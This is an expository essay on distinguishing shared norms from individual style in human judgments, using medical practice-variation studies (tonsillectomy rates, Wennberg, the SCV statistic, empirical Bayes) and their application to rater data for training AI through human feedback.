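# Separating shared norms from individual style across many human demonstrators

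## Why people facing the same case act differently

A demonstrator is a person whose actions or ratings serve as evidence of how a task should be done. Demonstrators doing the same kind of work rarely do it in quite the same way. An observer learning from them is usually looking for a shared norm, a standard that people in a group hold one another to, so that departures count as faults. The observer has to separate this norm from individual style, a stable way of acting that belongs to one person and that others need not follow. Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1930s, and AI developers face it whenever they train a model on the answers or ratings of many people.

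*Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017), a study led by the radiologist Richard Herzog, compared reports from ten imaging centres that scanned the lower spine of the same 63-year-old woman with low back pain within three weeks. The reports listed 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, one appeared in nine, and about a third appeared in only one. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20. Two spine specialists on the research team also read scans taken just before and just after the ten and settled on a diagnosis. Compared with their reading, the average report missed 10.9 of 25 findings and added 1.6 that the specialists did not see. The study covered only one patient, so its error rates cannot be generalized to radiology as a whole, and the researchers had expected marked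 variability. According to *HSS study underscores consequence of diagnostic errors for lumbar spine conditions*, in Becker's Spine Review, a research institute of the company Spreemo Health, of which Herzog was executive director, funded the study.

At least five things can produce such differences: chance, case mix, skill, preference and local custom. By chance, the same radiologist looking at the same images on another afternoon may mention a slight bulge that she passed over before. Case mix, the differences between the cases that people receive, often matters more, since a clinic full of retired labourers will report more worn discs than a clinic full of students. Using a single patient removes most of this effect, though each centre took its own images and some readers may have had poorer ones to work from. Readers also differ in skill, which is the ability to find what is there, and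 in their preferences about what to do with what they find. Two radiologists may both see a small, harmless bulge, and one reports it while the other thinks that a long list of harmless changes only frightens patients. Local custom is a practice that is common in one place or institution but not required elsewhere, such as using a centre's own template or vocabulary. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of agreement among three raters, mentions differing nomenclature as one possible reason why doctors seem to disagree.

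It is already hard to tell skill from preference here. A radiologist who chose not to mention the harmless bulge gets the same error mark as one who never saw it, because the two specialists' joint reading defines what a complete report contains.

Written cases at least remove differences between machines. In *The ICUPASS Study*, Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026) sent ten written descriptions of acutely ill patients to intensive care staff in the English West Midlands and asked how likely they would be to admit each one, on a ten-point scale. Eight consultants who took no further part had already sorted the patients into four clear admissions, three clear refusals and three ambiguous cases. The 47 senior doctors in the survey agreed closely on one of the clear refusals, with a median score of 1 and the middle half of the answers spanning a single point. For one of the patients sorted as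 a clear admission, the median was 7, but the middle half of the answers spanned six points, more than for any of the ambiguous cases. Everyone read the same descriptions, so case mix cannot explain this spread. The descriptions left out the wishes of the patient and the family, so some of the spread may come from different guesses about them.

### Agreement, habit and rule

Agreement is as hard to interpret as disagreement. Suppose every doctor in a hospital treats a complaint the same way. They may be following a rule, and would criticize a colleague who broke it. They may share a habit that none of them has thought about. They may all have trained under the same teacher and never seen an alternative. Or the hospital may not have the equipment for any other treatment. A record of what the doctors did would look the same in all four cases.

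In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from rules by comparing a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads on entering a church. In both groups, most people do the same thing most of the time. The cinema-goers' behaviour just happens to converge, and nobody need object when someone stays at home. Baring the head in church is a rule, which Hart said differs from a habit in three ways. First, people generally regard departures from a rule as faults and press one another to conform. Second, they generally think the criticism is justified, including most of those who receive it. Third, at least some members must see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the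 queen in the same way, but they also have views about how anyone should move it, which they express in words like "ought" and "wrong".

Hart set no threshold for how many people must accept a rule for it to be the group's rule. He thought this question no more worrying than how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. A rule can be the group's even if a minority rejects it entirely, and no one has to feel compelled by it.

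Rules also differ from habits in that a rule demonstrators accept can cover a case none of them has seen. A shared habit lets an observer predict only how they will act in the kinds of case they have already met. Hart imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects obey him out of habit. When Rex dies, that habit does not give his son the right to issue orders, or even make it likely that the subjects will obey him. If they had accepted a rule that the eldest son succeeds, the son would have the right at once and could expect obedience.

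*Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* (Adams, 2021) reviews two opposing objections that later philosophers made to Hart's account. People generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, but no rule requires it. Joseph Raz argued on similar grounds that a practice that meets Hart's conditions may show only that many people accept the same reasons. Ronald Dworkin objected that people can also appeal to a rule without a matching practice. A vegetarian among meat eaters can intelligibly claim that killing animals for food breaks a moral rule, although no practice in that society supports the claim. Adams answers that Hart wanted to distinguish a group that acts alike from a group that follows a rule, not to say what all rules consist in, and thinks Hart's remarks are good enough for that purpose. An observer who identifies norms by counting reproaches could still mistake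 standing back from the kerb for a norm, since parents scold children who stand too close, so the observer also has to note the grounds of the criticism.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri focuses on expectations instead. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she observes that behaviour alone would not distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the widespread practice of brushing one's teeth in the morning. People brush their teeth regardless of what they believe about their neighbours. By her definition, a social norm exists in a population when enough members know that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people also need the prospect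 of sanctions. The test is whether a person would still follow the rule after coming to believe that the others had stopped, or that nobody minded. Bicchieri also distinguishes the "ought" of obligation from the "ought" of prudence, as when one ought to drive on the right so as not to die, and standing back from the kerb is likewise a matter of prudence.

Behaviour can mislead an observer about which norms exist and whether people support them. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them under an obligation. A norm of returning favours shaped much of their behaviour, but a visitor would seldom have seen anyone return one. In other groups, everyone follows a norm that most of them dislike, because each person believes the others approve of it.

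Asking people directly helps, but their answers can mislead. When researchers interviewed landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of them were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people also tend to infer what ought to be done from what is usually done. A demonstrator who has seen only one way of doing a job may therefore defend it as the correct one.

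### The right amount of variation

An observer who knows that a practice is not a norm may still want to know whether it ought to vary. Medicine has the most developed answer. Practice variation means differences in what clinicians do for similar patients, and unwarranted variation is the part that illness, patient preference and medical evidence do not explain. Doctors have had evidence of large unexplained differences since a 1938 study of tonsillectomy rates in England and Wales. John Wennberg, an American physician, later mapped such differences across 306 regions of the United States, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) divides care into three categories that differ in how much variation is right.

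Effective care is treatment that good studies have proved to work and that involves no serious trade-off depending on what the patient wants. Nearly every eligible patient should receive it, so differences between places reflect how far each falls short. Wennberg's example is prescribing beta blockers, a type of heart drug, to patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. He compared 37 regions that contained leading American heart hospitals and found that 83% of ideal candidates received the drug in the best region, but fewer than 40% did in the worst.

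Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with two or more acceptable treatments, such as removing the lump or the whole breast in early breast cancer. The right rate for each treatment is the rate at which properly informed patients would choose it. Medical evidence cannot determine that rate, and two towns may justifiably differ if their patients want different things. Wennberg objected that doctors' opinions usually determine which treatment patients get. Residents of New Haven were more than twice as likely as Bostonians to have coronary bypass surgery, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. The two populations were demographically similar and had nearly identical overall rates of surgery. Wennberg also cited trials in which patients who had help understanding their options chose a different pattern of treatment from patients in ordinary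 care.

Medical theory offers little guidance on the right rate of supply-sensitive care, which includes specialist visits, tests and hospital stays for the chronically ill. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so doubling the number of cardiologists roughly halves the time between a patient's visits. Among regions with highly reputed hospitals, patients in their last six months of life had fewer than four consultations each in the lowest region and 23 in the highest. Wennberg argued for less care because people in high-spending regions did not live longer. He also remarked that academic physicians find it hard to believe that the capacity of the system around them, which they cannot observe, shapes their practice so strongly. Such practice is an unusually clear case of local custom. It is not a rule by Hart's test, because a whole region can converge on it without anyone holding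 anyone else to it.

The boundaries of these categories depend on how well researchers have measured illness. If patients in one region are sicker in ways the records do not capture, the difference in their treatment will look like a custom of their doctors. In *Unwarranted Variations in Care*, Miranda (2014) mentions that James Reschovsky explained the same Medicare data differently from Wennberg, and leaves open how much of the variation is unwarranted.

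### A model of judgment

Statisticians write the problem as a sum:

judgment = average + item effect + person effect + person-by-item effect + occasion noise

Suppose doctors score how much each patient needs an intensive care bed, and the average over all doctors and patients is 5. One patient is sicker than most, which adds 2. The doctor who sees him is generally reluctant to admit, which subtracts 1, but she worries more than her colleagues do about this particular illness, which adds 1.5. She is also a little stricter than usual today, which subtracts 0.5, so her score is 7. Researchers on human judgment call the spread of the person effects (such as her general reluctance) level noise, and the spread of the person-by-item effects (such as her added worry about this illness) pattern noise.

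A random effect is a person's, place's or item's deviation from the average, treated as a draw from a distribution whose width the analyst estimates. This makes sense when the doctors in a study represent a larger group. If the draws are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is one source's share of that total. The following figures are invented.

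| Source | Variance | Share of total (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (item effect) | 4 | 0.50 |
| Doctor (person effect) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Doctor-by-patient effect | 2 | 0.25 |
| Occasion noise | 1 | 0.125 |
| Total | 8 | 1.00 |

The word "correlation" in the name is literal. If two doctors are drawn at random for each of many patients, their scores have only the patient in common, so they correlate at 4/8, or 0.50. If one doctor is drawn at random for each patient and scores that patient twice, without remembering the first score, the two scores share everything except the occasion and correlate at 7/8, or about 0.88.

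Researchers can therefore separate these sources only if the right doctors judge the right patients. If every doctor sees only her own patients, the person effect also includes differences in case mix. The last two sources can't be separated when every doctor scores every patient just once. Chacko and colleagues collected one answer per doctor per patient, so a doctor's settled disagreement about a patient would look the same in their data as a passing mood.

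The terms of the sum do not match the five sources of difference one for one. Occasion noise is roughly the same as chance. But skill and preference both enter the person effect and the person-by-item effect: a doctor may score low because she misses signs of danger or because she thinks intensive care does frail people more harm than good. More scores of the same kind would not show which. Statisticians treat this as a question of identification, which asks whether the data, even in unlimited quantity, could distinguish two explanations. Local custom is part of the differences between doctors when they come from many hospitals, but when they all come from one hospital it becomes part of the average and the item effects, along with whatever norms, habits, training and equipment they share.

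With the figures in the table, averaging four doctors' scores for each patient cuts the variance from the other three sources from 4 to 1 and raises the patient's share from 0.50 to 0.80. This is a clear gain if the doctors' differences are errors, but if some are defensible preferences, the average may not match how any real doctor scores patients. Averaging also doesn't remove any custom that all four doctors share.

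### How human feedback trains an AI system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes two points at which developers of language models use human judgments. One comes after a model has trained on a very large body of text by predicting the next piece of a word. Demonstrators write good answers to sample requests, and the developers adjust the model to make those answers more probable. If seven in ten demonstrators begin with an apology, this training pushes the model towards apologising about seven times in ten, whether or not anyone thinks an apology is called for.

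Good answers are expensive to write and easier to compare, so the developers next collect preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better. From these they fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

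probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 0.5 if their scores are equal and about 0.73 if the first leads by one point. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only relative scores. The developers fit the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In the last stage, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the version trained on demonstrations.

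A rater can prefer one response to another for several reasons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One response was simply "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater may have rewarded the right name, which almost anyone would demand, or the cautious manner, which is closer to taste, but the recorded choice would be the same in either case.

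The standard formula has a score for each response but no term for the rater. It keeps the variance model's item effect and combines the person effect, the person-by-item effect and the occasion noise into randomness in the choice. Liu and colleagues describe this as an assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism. Suppose that 100 people compare two responses once each and 60 choose the first. Each person might lean slightly towards the first and choose it six times in ten, or 60 might firmly prefer the first and 40 just as firmly prefer the second. The raters share a ranking only in the former case, but both cases produce the same tally and the same reward model, so developers who pool the answers under this formula are assuming a shared ranking.

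Some researchers add a number for each rater that measures how closely that person's choices follow the common scores. This allows for careless or inexpert raters, but it still assumes a single correct ranking, so it treats a person with consistent but unusual tastes as unreliable. Others fit separate scores for individuals or subgroups. Liu and colleagues regard choosing what to estimate as the central challenge for statisticians. A developer might want the average person's ranking, one for each subgroup, one for each user, or an aggregate that is robust to conflict among raters. Researchers have yet to establish the conditions under which sparse and contradictory comparisons would identify any of these.

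## Tonsillectomy rates and the test for variation beyond chance

For several decades of the twentieth century, tonsil removal, or tonsillectomy, was the most common reason British children went into hospital. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *‘A Wicked Operation’?*, traces its popularity partly to how Britain organised and paid for medicine. From 1908 a School Medical Service inspected children of every class, so doctors found more tonsils that looked diseased. Surgeons commonly earned a fee for each operation, which was quick and mostly safe. Many also believed that an infection in one part of the body could cause disease elsewhere, so tonsillectomy seemed to protect against tuberculosis. Some operated for complaints as minor as bad breath.

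Goodman (2019), a conference presentation, reproduced the official figures for children in public elementary schools. Operations in England and Wales rose from 47,685 in 1923 to 110,239 in 1931, then fell by a third in three years. In London they fell by almost half over the same three years. London County Council (1925) had already tried to work out how much of the rise came from case mix. It had inspected 17,000 more new infant pupils than the year before, and younger children more often had enlarged tonsils, but the change in ages explained only a quarter of the increase in referrals.

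*Theory and Measurement in the Study of Medical Practice Variation* (Mercuri, 2013) describes how J. Alison Glover, a British public health doctor, studied geographic differences in tonsillectomy rates. In 1932 Glover and a colleague, Wilson, found that English and Welsh children had the operation several times as often as German children. In 1938 Glover compared school districts within England and Wales. The rates did not follow overcrowding, poverty, bad housing, climate or the general efficiency of the local school medical service. Well-to-do children had more operations than poor ones, although nobody had shown that they had more tonsillitis. Some districts had cut their rates drastically without bad results. Glover concluded that the pattern "defies any explanation, save that of variations of medical opinion".

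He reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so anything he had not measured could still explain part of the pattern, including chance in districts with few children. The term "medical opinion" also covers skill, preference and local custom without distinguishing between them.

According to Dwyer-Hemmings, surgeons disagreed about whether to remove the whole tonsil or only part of it, and the leading London medical societies favoured complete removal. When one practitioner told the Royal Society of Medicine that he had performed the partial operation on his own child, he met "loud cries of disapproval". By Hart's test, complete removal was at least close to a rule for that audience. The rate of surgery was closer to a custom, since surgeons in neighbouring districts with very different rates could carry on for years without criticising each other.

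### Three panels of doctors in New York

Tonsillectomy rates could always differ between districts because the children differ. The American Child Health Association avoided this problem by having several groups of doctors examine the same children. It ran the study with New York City's health and education departments, and the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company paid for it. The association's *Physical defects* (1934) gives the full account. The paediatrician Harry Bakwin made the tonsil results famous in 1945, and Time's *Medicine Doctor Spare the Scalpel* reported his account.

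The association started with 1,000 eleven-year-olds, of whom about 61% had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the remaining 390 or so and recommended surgery for nearly half. A second group of doctors examined the children whom the first group had passed, and again recommended surgery for nearly half. After a third group had done the same, 65 children remained for whom no doctor had recommended surgery. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* wrongly describes these 65 as the only children who had not had the operation.

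The doctors selected about 45% of the children in each round, since three rounds left 65 of the 390 and 390 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 is about 65. If all the doctors had applied one standard without error, the second group would have selected nobody. Even an imperfect shared standard should have made the proportion fall, because each round removes the children with the worst tonsils. Suppose half of the 390 had bad tonsils and an 80% chance of selection at each examination, while the other half had good tonsils and a 10% chance. The first group would select 45%, but the second would select only 23% and the third 13%, leaving about 144 children.

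The actual result is what one would expect if the doctors had tossed a slightly biased coin for each child. In the variance model, this would mean that the item effect was close to zero among these children, who still had their tonsils at age eleven. Another possibility is that each group assumed that about half of any roomful of children needed the operation, and picked the half with the worst tonsils. The doctors could then have agreed perfectly about which tonsils were worse, and would have shared a custom about how many to remove. To tell these explanations apart, the association would have needed the later groups to examine the rejected and accepted children together, without knowing which were which.

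### Neighbouring towns in Vermont

In the late 1960s Vermont set up a data system that let researchers calculate how much medical care each community used. John Wennberg and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn used it to compare 13 areas, each defined by where its residents went to hospital. Their paper, *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973), reported wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, spending and use of services. They took the differences in use as a sign of considerable uncertainty about what works. Mercuri notes that the number of physicians per head was also poorly related to residents' age, which Wennberg and Gittelsohn used as a rough measure of need.

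The best-known comparison is between Stowe and Waterbury, two towns ten miles apart. According to *Braveheart*, Mahar's profile of Wennberg in the magazine Dartmouth Medicine, 70% of children in Stowe had had their tonsils removed by age 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury. Other accounts give different percentages. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, but would have gone to school in Stowe if the family had lived about 100 yards further north. He thought it implausible that the need for the operation could differ so much between such similar places.

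Wennberg and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* in 1977 how Vermont's tonsillectomy rates had changed between 1969 and 1973, after surgeons had seen their own figures next to those of other areas. Goodman's presentation includes a chart of the 13 areas from this paper, with Morrisville marked in both years. Morrisville had the highest rate in 1969, and its rate fell steeply after the local doctors reviewed their reasons for operating.

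The feedback probably helped, but it doesn't explain the whole fall. The operation was becoming less common across the United States. Mahar reports that half of American children had it in the 1930s and 1940s, but only a quarter did by 1973. Chance also usually contributes to an area having the highest rate in a given year, so that rate would tend to drop afterwards even if nobody did anything. Still, doctors who abandon a practice after seeing their neighbours' rates were probably not treating it as a binding standard.

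### Subtracting chance

Even if every district had the same underlying rate, their yearly counts would differ by chance. In 1982 Klim McPherson, Wennberg and two colleagues compared surgery in New England, England and Norway using the systematic component of variation (SCV), a statistic that removes the expected effect of chance.

The analyst first calculates E, the number of operations each area would have if its residents in each age and sex group had operations at the whole region's rate for that group. The observed number is O. Each area has a true relative rate, which would be 1.2 if its doctors operated 20% more than the region's average for similar people. These true rates average 1 across the areas, and the analyst wants to know their variance, σ².

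Counts of rare and independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Chance therefore contributes a variance of E to an area's count. Real differences between areas contribute E²σ², because the relative rate multiplies E. So on average:

(O − E)² = E + E²σ²

Dividing by E² gives:

(O − E)²/E² = 1/E + σ²

The term 1/E is the part due to chance. Subtracting it for each area, averaging over the N areas and multiplying by 100 gives the statistic:

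SCV = 100/N × [sum of (O − E)²/E² − sum of 1/E]

The following invented examples have identical ratios of observed to expected operations.

| | Larger areas | Smaller areas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected operations in each area | 50 | 10 |
| Observed operations | 30, 45, 55, 70 | 6, 9, 11, 14 |
| Observed divided by expected | 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 |
| Sum of (O − E)²/E² | 0.34 | 0.34 |
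| Sum of 1/E | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| SCV | 6.5 | −1.5 |

In the larger areas, an SCV of 6.5 means an estimated variance of 0.065 in the true relative rates. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.25, so an area's true rate is typically about 25% above or below the average. In the smaller areas the estimate is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the analyst treats it as zero, meaning that the counts differ no more than expected by chance.

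The rates in the smaller areas may still differ. Even if they were identical, the SCV would scatter around zero from year to year with a standard deviation of about 7.2, so a true SCV of 6.5 would be hard to detect. (For N areas of equal size, the standard deviation is roughly 100 × √[(2 + 1/E)/(N × E²)].) In the larger areas the standard deviation is only about 1.4, so a result of 6.5 is hard to attribute to chance.

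Simpler statistics work poorly here. The extremal quotient, which is the highest rate divided by the lowest, is 2.3 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference in the strength of the evidence. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of (O − E)²/E, does reflect it. It is 17 for the larger areas and 3.4 for the smaller ones, and the usual threshold for significance with four areas is 7.8. But chi-squared grows with the number of operations even when the true variation stays the same, so it is a poor measure of how much the areas vary.

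### Empirical Bayes and shrinkage

The SCV gives every area the same weight, so a noisy rate from a small rural district counts as much as a reliable one from a city. Empirical Bayes methods weight areas by how much information each provides. The analyst treats each area's true relative rate as a random effect drawn from a distribution of some standard shape, and uses all the areas to estimate the distribution's width. The width measures the variation between areas and also helps the analyst estimate the rate in each one.

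An area's own ratio, O/E, is a noisy guide to its true rate when E is small. The method pulls the ratio towards the average of 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a convenient shape for quantities that cannot be negative, the formula is simple:

estimate = 1 + w × (O/E − 1), where w = σ²/(σ² + 1/E)

The weight w is the share of the variance in the ratio that comes from real differences. Suppose σ² is 0.065 and an area had 40% more operations than expected. If 50 operations were expected, w is about 0.76 and the estimate is 31% above average. If only 10 were expected, w is 0.39 and the estimate is 16% above average. If the areas do not seem to vary beyond chance, σ² is zero and every area's estimate is the average.

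Shrinkage helps avoid publicly blaming a district for bad luck. On average it makes the estimates more accurate, but it can hide a small district that really is unusual, because there is little evidence to distinguish that district from an unlucky one. The estimates also depend on the assumption that all the areas belong to one distribution. If a few hospitals in a region have an entirely different policy from the rest, pulling their estimates towards the average of the others may be a mistake.

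### A comparison of the statistics in Spain

Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, tested eight statistics on hospital records from 2002. Their 147 health areas covered three quarters of the Spanish population and ranged from fewer than 50,000 people to more than a million. They chose six procedures or conditions, expecting three to vary little between areas and three to vary a lot. Their empirical Bayes statistic is the variance of the logarithms of the true relative rates, and they assumed that these logarithms follow a normal distribution. The table shows their SCV and empirical Bayes figures multiplied by 100 to match the scale above.

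| Procedure or condition | Cases per 10,000 people | Chi-squared | SCV | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker implant | 3.8 | 1,307 | 12 | 13 |
| Appendectomy | 8.9 | 2,331 | 11 | 8 |
| Hip fracture admission | 10.6 | 2,395 | 7 | 7 |
| Leg amputation | 2.2 | 1,171 | 20 | 17 |
| Hernia repair | 6.7 | 3,531 | 17 | 17 |
| Knee replacement | 7.4 | 5,164 | 25 | 27 |

The researchers repeatedly simulated counts in which every area had the same rate for people of the same age and sex, to see how much variation chance alone would produce. All six procedures varied more than this, including admission for a broken hip, where doctors have little choice about whether to admit. With so many areas, even modest differences can be distinguished from chance, and Ibáñez and colleagues warn that most procedures in an atlas of this size should be expected to show a significant result. The size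 of the differences is therefore more useful to know than whether they are significant.

The statistics ranked the procedures differently. Chi-squared placed leg amputation last, below hip fracture, mainly because amputations are rare, but amputation's SCV was almost three times as high as hip fracture's. The researchers could not calculate the extremal quotient for pacemakers or hernia repair because some areas had no cases. Unusual areas also affected the SCV. When the researchers dropped the most extreme 5% of areas at each end, the SCV for knee replacement fell from 25 to 14.

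The researchers tested the statistics on simulated data, where they knew the true variation. They kept the Spanish population structure and gave all areas the same true rate except for 10, 20 or 40 chosen at random, where the rate was 20% or 60% higher. They simulated each combination 2,000 times, using the frequencies of the most common and the rarest of the six procedures. Only the SCV and the empirical Bayes statistic gave comparable values for common and rare procedures with the same true variation. The coefficients of variation, which divide the standard deviation of the rates by their mean, made rare procedures look more variable, while chi-squared made common ones look more variable. The researchers recommended empirical Bayes above the others because it gave narrower intervals than the SCV for rare procedures and detected variation about as often as chi-squared.

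Their simulations used only two sizes of difference and two overall rates, and assumed that events were independent, which isn't true when the same patient is admitted repeatedly. Like Wennberg's regional comparisons, both statistics also count unrecorded differences in illness as systematic variation. Ibáñez and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but had no reliable figures on how common each disease was in each area.

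### Which rate is right?

An SCV well above zero shows that the areas differ by more than luck. Many researchers also presume that this extra variation is unwarranted. *Mapping and managing geographic variation in elective surgeries through user-friendly data presentation* (Caputo, Vainieri and Nuti, 2025), for example, describes variation beyond chance as "presumably unwarranted". Mercuri and the health economist Amiram Gafni questioned this inference in a 2011 review, which Mercuri included in his thesis. They found that few researchers explicitly separated warranted from unwarranted variation, and that the field had no clear, consistent definition for doing so.

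Without such a definition, a spread in rates can't show which rate is right. If 20% of children in one town lose their tonsils and 70% do in another, the first town may be neglecting sick children, the second may be operating on healthy ones, or both may be operating too much. A narrow spread doesn't show that the rates are right either, because every district may be making the same mistake. Mercuri, in work with Gafni and Stephen Birch, adds that these studies measure how much care people use, while planners need to know how much care people need. If one district has twice as much disease as another but the same rate of surgery, its sick residents get half as much treatment, yet the SCV will show no variation.

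Records also leave out circumstances that may properly affect treatment. In a pilot experiment, Mercuri gave emergency doctors written cases covered by clinical guidelines. Some cases included details of the patient's social situation, and the results suggested that such details might influence what doctors planned to do. A doctor who departs from the guideline because a patient has nobody at home to help may be using good judgment, but the decision looks the same as an arbitrary one in a table of rates.

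Wennberg and Gittelsohn had conceded part of this from the start. According to Dartmouth Medicine, they wrote that they could not say which rate was a better allocation of resources, and that too much care was presumably as likely as too little. Their argument depends only on the claim that the rates cannot all be right. If two towns have equally healthy children and parents who want the same things, at least one town is treating some children wrongly. Researchers can use the comparison to decide where to run trials, and Wennberg thought that not knowing the right rate had serious consequences. He estimated that tonsillectomy would cost the country less than $200 million a year at the low rates he saw in parts of Maine, and nearly $1 billion at the high rates. In Vermont from 1969 to 1973 and Maine in 1973, a total of three patients had also died after the operation.

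This is a good reply, and it justifies investigating a large SCV. But it assumes that the towns are alike in illness and preference, which the SCV cannot establish. The assumption is easy to accept for tonsillectomy in the two Vermont towns, because such a large difference in need between close neighbours would be extraordinary. It needs evidence when the gap is smaller and the places are less similar.

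Some later evidence fits Wennberg's view that uncertainty about treatment produces variation. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* (van Munster, Halperin and colleagues, 2024) covers back surgery across the Netherlands from 2016 to 2019. Good trials and national guidelines covered two common operations, which relieve pressure on a nerve by removing part of a disc or of the bone around it. The evidence for another operation, which joins vertebrae with metal implants, was weak. Across postal areas, the SCV was 3.9 for the well-studied operations and 19.9 for the poorly studied one. The researchers had predicted that the poorly studied operation would vary more.

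The comparison is still observational. Fusion is much rarer than the other operations, surgeons use it for different patients, and the records did not include disease severity. One postal area had very few operations of any kind, probably because its residents went to Belgium for surgery. When van Munster and colleagues compared the areas served by groups of hospitals, the SCVs fell to 1.5 and 8.6. The gap remained, but the SCVs depended heavily on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

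### Variation in recent work

Almost ninety years after Glover's study, a child's chance of having a tonsillectomy still depends on where the child lives. Caputo and colleagues calculated SCVs for 14 planned operations in the 26 health districts of Tuscany. Tonsillectomy had an SCV of 9.7 in 2022, and the crude rate in the highest district was about three and a half times that in the lowest. By the square-root rule, a district's true rate typically differed from the average by about 31%. Coronary bypass surgery (SCV 52) and varicose vein removal (47) varied more than tonsillectomy, while hip replacement (0.4) hardly varied beyond chance.

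These figures are especially interesting because Tuscany routinely does what Wennberg did in Vermont. The region has had a public system for evaluating performance since 2004, has compared rates of planned surgery since 2010, and holds yearly meetings where managers and clinicians review the results. Caputo and colleagues report that the system has influenced behaviour, but that variation has persisted for some operations that lack clear clinical standards. The SCVs for the most variable operations stayed high every year from 2019 to 2022. Feedback can apparently show doctors that their rates differ without giving them a reason to settle on any particular rate.

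Readers should not rely much on labels such as "high variation". Caputo and colleagues call an SCV below 3 low, from 3 to 5.4 moderate, up to 10 high, and above 10 very high. Van Munster and colleagues call everything below 5 low. Bowel resection in Tuscany, with an SCV of 4.8, is moderate on the first scale and low on the second. Neither set of cut-offs follows from the mathematics of the statistic.

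The variation also persists outside Tuscany. In a review of unwarranted clinical variation, Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that researchers have documented it in nearly every field of medicine for more than five decades, and that decades of standardisation have not eliminated it. Other study designs, such as following doctors who move from one region to another, are better suited to finding its cause.

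### When the areas are raters

Researchers can apply the same test to people who judge items, such as raters who mark chatbot responses as unacceptable. O becomes the number of responses a rater rejects, and E the number an average rater would have rejected from the same set. To calculate E, the researcher must either have several raters judge each response or assign responses to raters at random. Otherwise, differences in the responses raters receive will look like differences in how strict the raters are.

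The allowance for chance also needs to change when rejections are common. The Poisson formula suits rare events, but a rater who judges 20 responses cannot reject more than 20. If each response has a probability p of rejection, the chance term is (1 − p)/E, not 1/E. For example, if p is one half and four raters judging 20 responses each reject 6, 9, 11 and 14, the counts match those from the smaller areas above, where the SCV was −1.5. The corrected term raises the SCV to 3.5. This is only about one standard deviation of the scatter expected from chance, so four raters with 20 items each are too few to show whether raters differ in severity.

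More raters help with this question even if each judges very little. Suppose that true severity varies among raters as much as surgery rates did among the larger areas, with an SCV of 6.5, and that the researcher wants this value to be at least twice the standard deviation due to chance. When rejections are rare, this takes about 20 raters if each is expected to reject 10 responses, and about 590 if each is expected to reject two.

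Such a large pool would show that raters differ but very little about any one of them. With two expected rejections, the shrinkage weight is about 0.12, so if a rater rejected four responses, twice the expected number, the best estimate of their severity is only 12% above average. Describing an individual's style requires many more judgments from that person, and those judgments must be reasonably independent. Ten responses from the same conversation provide less information than ten from separate conversations, much as repeated admissions of one patient provide less than admissions of different patients in hospital data.

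Comparing raters' totals can reveal only level noise, the differences in their overall severity, no matter how many judgments each rater makes. It cannot reveal pattern noise, because two raters who each reject five of 20 responses have the same total even if they reject entirely different responses. The three groups of doctors in New York each selected nearly half of the children they examined. A researcher comparing only those proportions would have found almost no variation between the groups, even though the second and third groups recommended surgery for children whom other doctors had just declared healthy.

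## Doctors who move and the split between personal habit and local practice

Treatment rates may differ between two regions because their doctors have different habits, or because the doctors work with different hospitals, colleagues and patients. If no doctor ever moved, even unlimited data could not separate these explanations, since each doctor would always be observed in the same surroundings. Economists therefore study doctors who move, an approach called a mover design. They attribute changes that appear as soon as a doctor arrives to the new place, and practices that she keeps to her own habits.

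Suppose 40% of heart attack patients in one region have an invasive test, against 60% in another. A doctor who tested 37% of her patients in the low-use region moves to the high-use one. Her rate would rise by 20 points to 57% if the surroundings explained the whole gap, and stay at 37% if doctors' habits did. If it rises to 49%, she has closed 12 of the 20 points, so the place explains 60% of the gap and doctors' habits explain 40%. She is compared with her own earlier rate, so testing slightly less than her old colleagues doesn't affect the result.

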